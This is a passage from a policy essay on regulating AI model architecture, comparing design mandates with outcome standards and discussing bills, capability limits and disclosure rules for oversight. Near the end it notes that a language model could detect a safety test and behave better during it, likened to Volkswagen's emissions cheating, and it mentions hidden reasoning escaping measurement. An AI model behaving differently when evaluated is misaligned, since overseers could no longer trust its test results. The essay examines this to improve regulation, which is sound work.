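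The SAFE AI Act's sponsors emphasize safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Hyper-connections, attention residuals and recurrent depth all entered large released models in the 18 months before December 2026, so a rule about architecture could be out of date before it took effect.

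Other proposals also concentrate on what a model or company must be able to do. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). A company could probably do that with the software and machines around the model. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage (The Brussels Times, *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law*, 2026). Even safety organizations have concentrated on outcomes and testing. ARI (2026) and many other groups signed a letter asking Senate leaders for binding standards and mandatory independent audits, but they did not request particular designs.

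In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed instead that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web). Laboratories would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Pachocki suggested perplexity as the measure.

A limit on capability would make safer but less efficient architectures easier to adopt. A laboratory with a multiplier of 0.95 would still spend $26 million more to reach the limit, but a more efficient rival couldn't use its advantage to go beyond it. A limit on training compute, which the SAFE AI Act's power over inputs might allow, would also slow AI development but would make these architectures harder to adopt. The laboratory couldn't buy more compute to make up for the less efficient design, so its model would be worse.

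A limit on perplexity would control unwritten reasoning poorly if loops add more of it than perplexity predicts. Laboratories that had reached the limit would then have more reason to look for improvements that add unwritten reasoning without a matching change in perplexity.

### Requiring a design or a result

The case against mandating an architecture is strong. Suppose a regulator had required SoLU in 2022 because of its results in smaller models. Companies would have had to use a design whose benefit nearly vanished in the largest model tested and that Anthropic's own researchers had set aside by the following year. The mandate would also have locked in SoLU by discouraging work on alternatives, since companies couldn't have used them.

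Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that legislators also have to choose safety measures in advance, prefer ones that outsiders can verify, and expect companies to lobby for changes. A developer that wants to reduce risk will look for the greatest reduction per dollar, while one acting under outside pressure will look for the cheapest way to satisfy whoever is applying it. An inspector can confirm from the code that a model has the required layers, which makes architecture tempting to regulate, but this wouldn't show that the layers make the model safer.

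A standard based on results avoids some of these mistakes. A regulator could require that a released model take at least a certain amount of training to regain dangerous biological knowledge. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, both simple filtering and masking would have met a standard of 80 million training tokens, so a developer could have chosen filtering, which is cheaper. A standard for prompt injection could limit how often attackers succeed when they adapt to the defense.

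Results are harder to specify for interpretability and monitoring. Martino Lena argues that European regulators still rely partly on companies to define safety and decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation, and proposes a public classification that would make these choices visible. Companies can also pass a test without meeting its purpose. In 2015 the EPA revealed that Volkswagen had equipped nearly 500,000 American diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. A language model could likewise detect a safety test and behave better during it, even if nobody planned this.

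Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring companies to disclose the parts of a design that affect oversight, without choosing the design for them. Companies could report, for example, how many layers a model applies per token, whether information can pass between tokens outside the written text, and how the model marks untrusted input. An auditor with these facts could check Pachocki's statement about Astra's depth in minutes.
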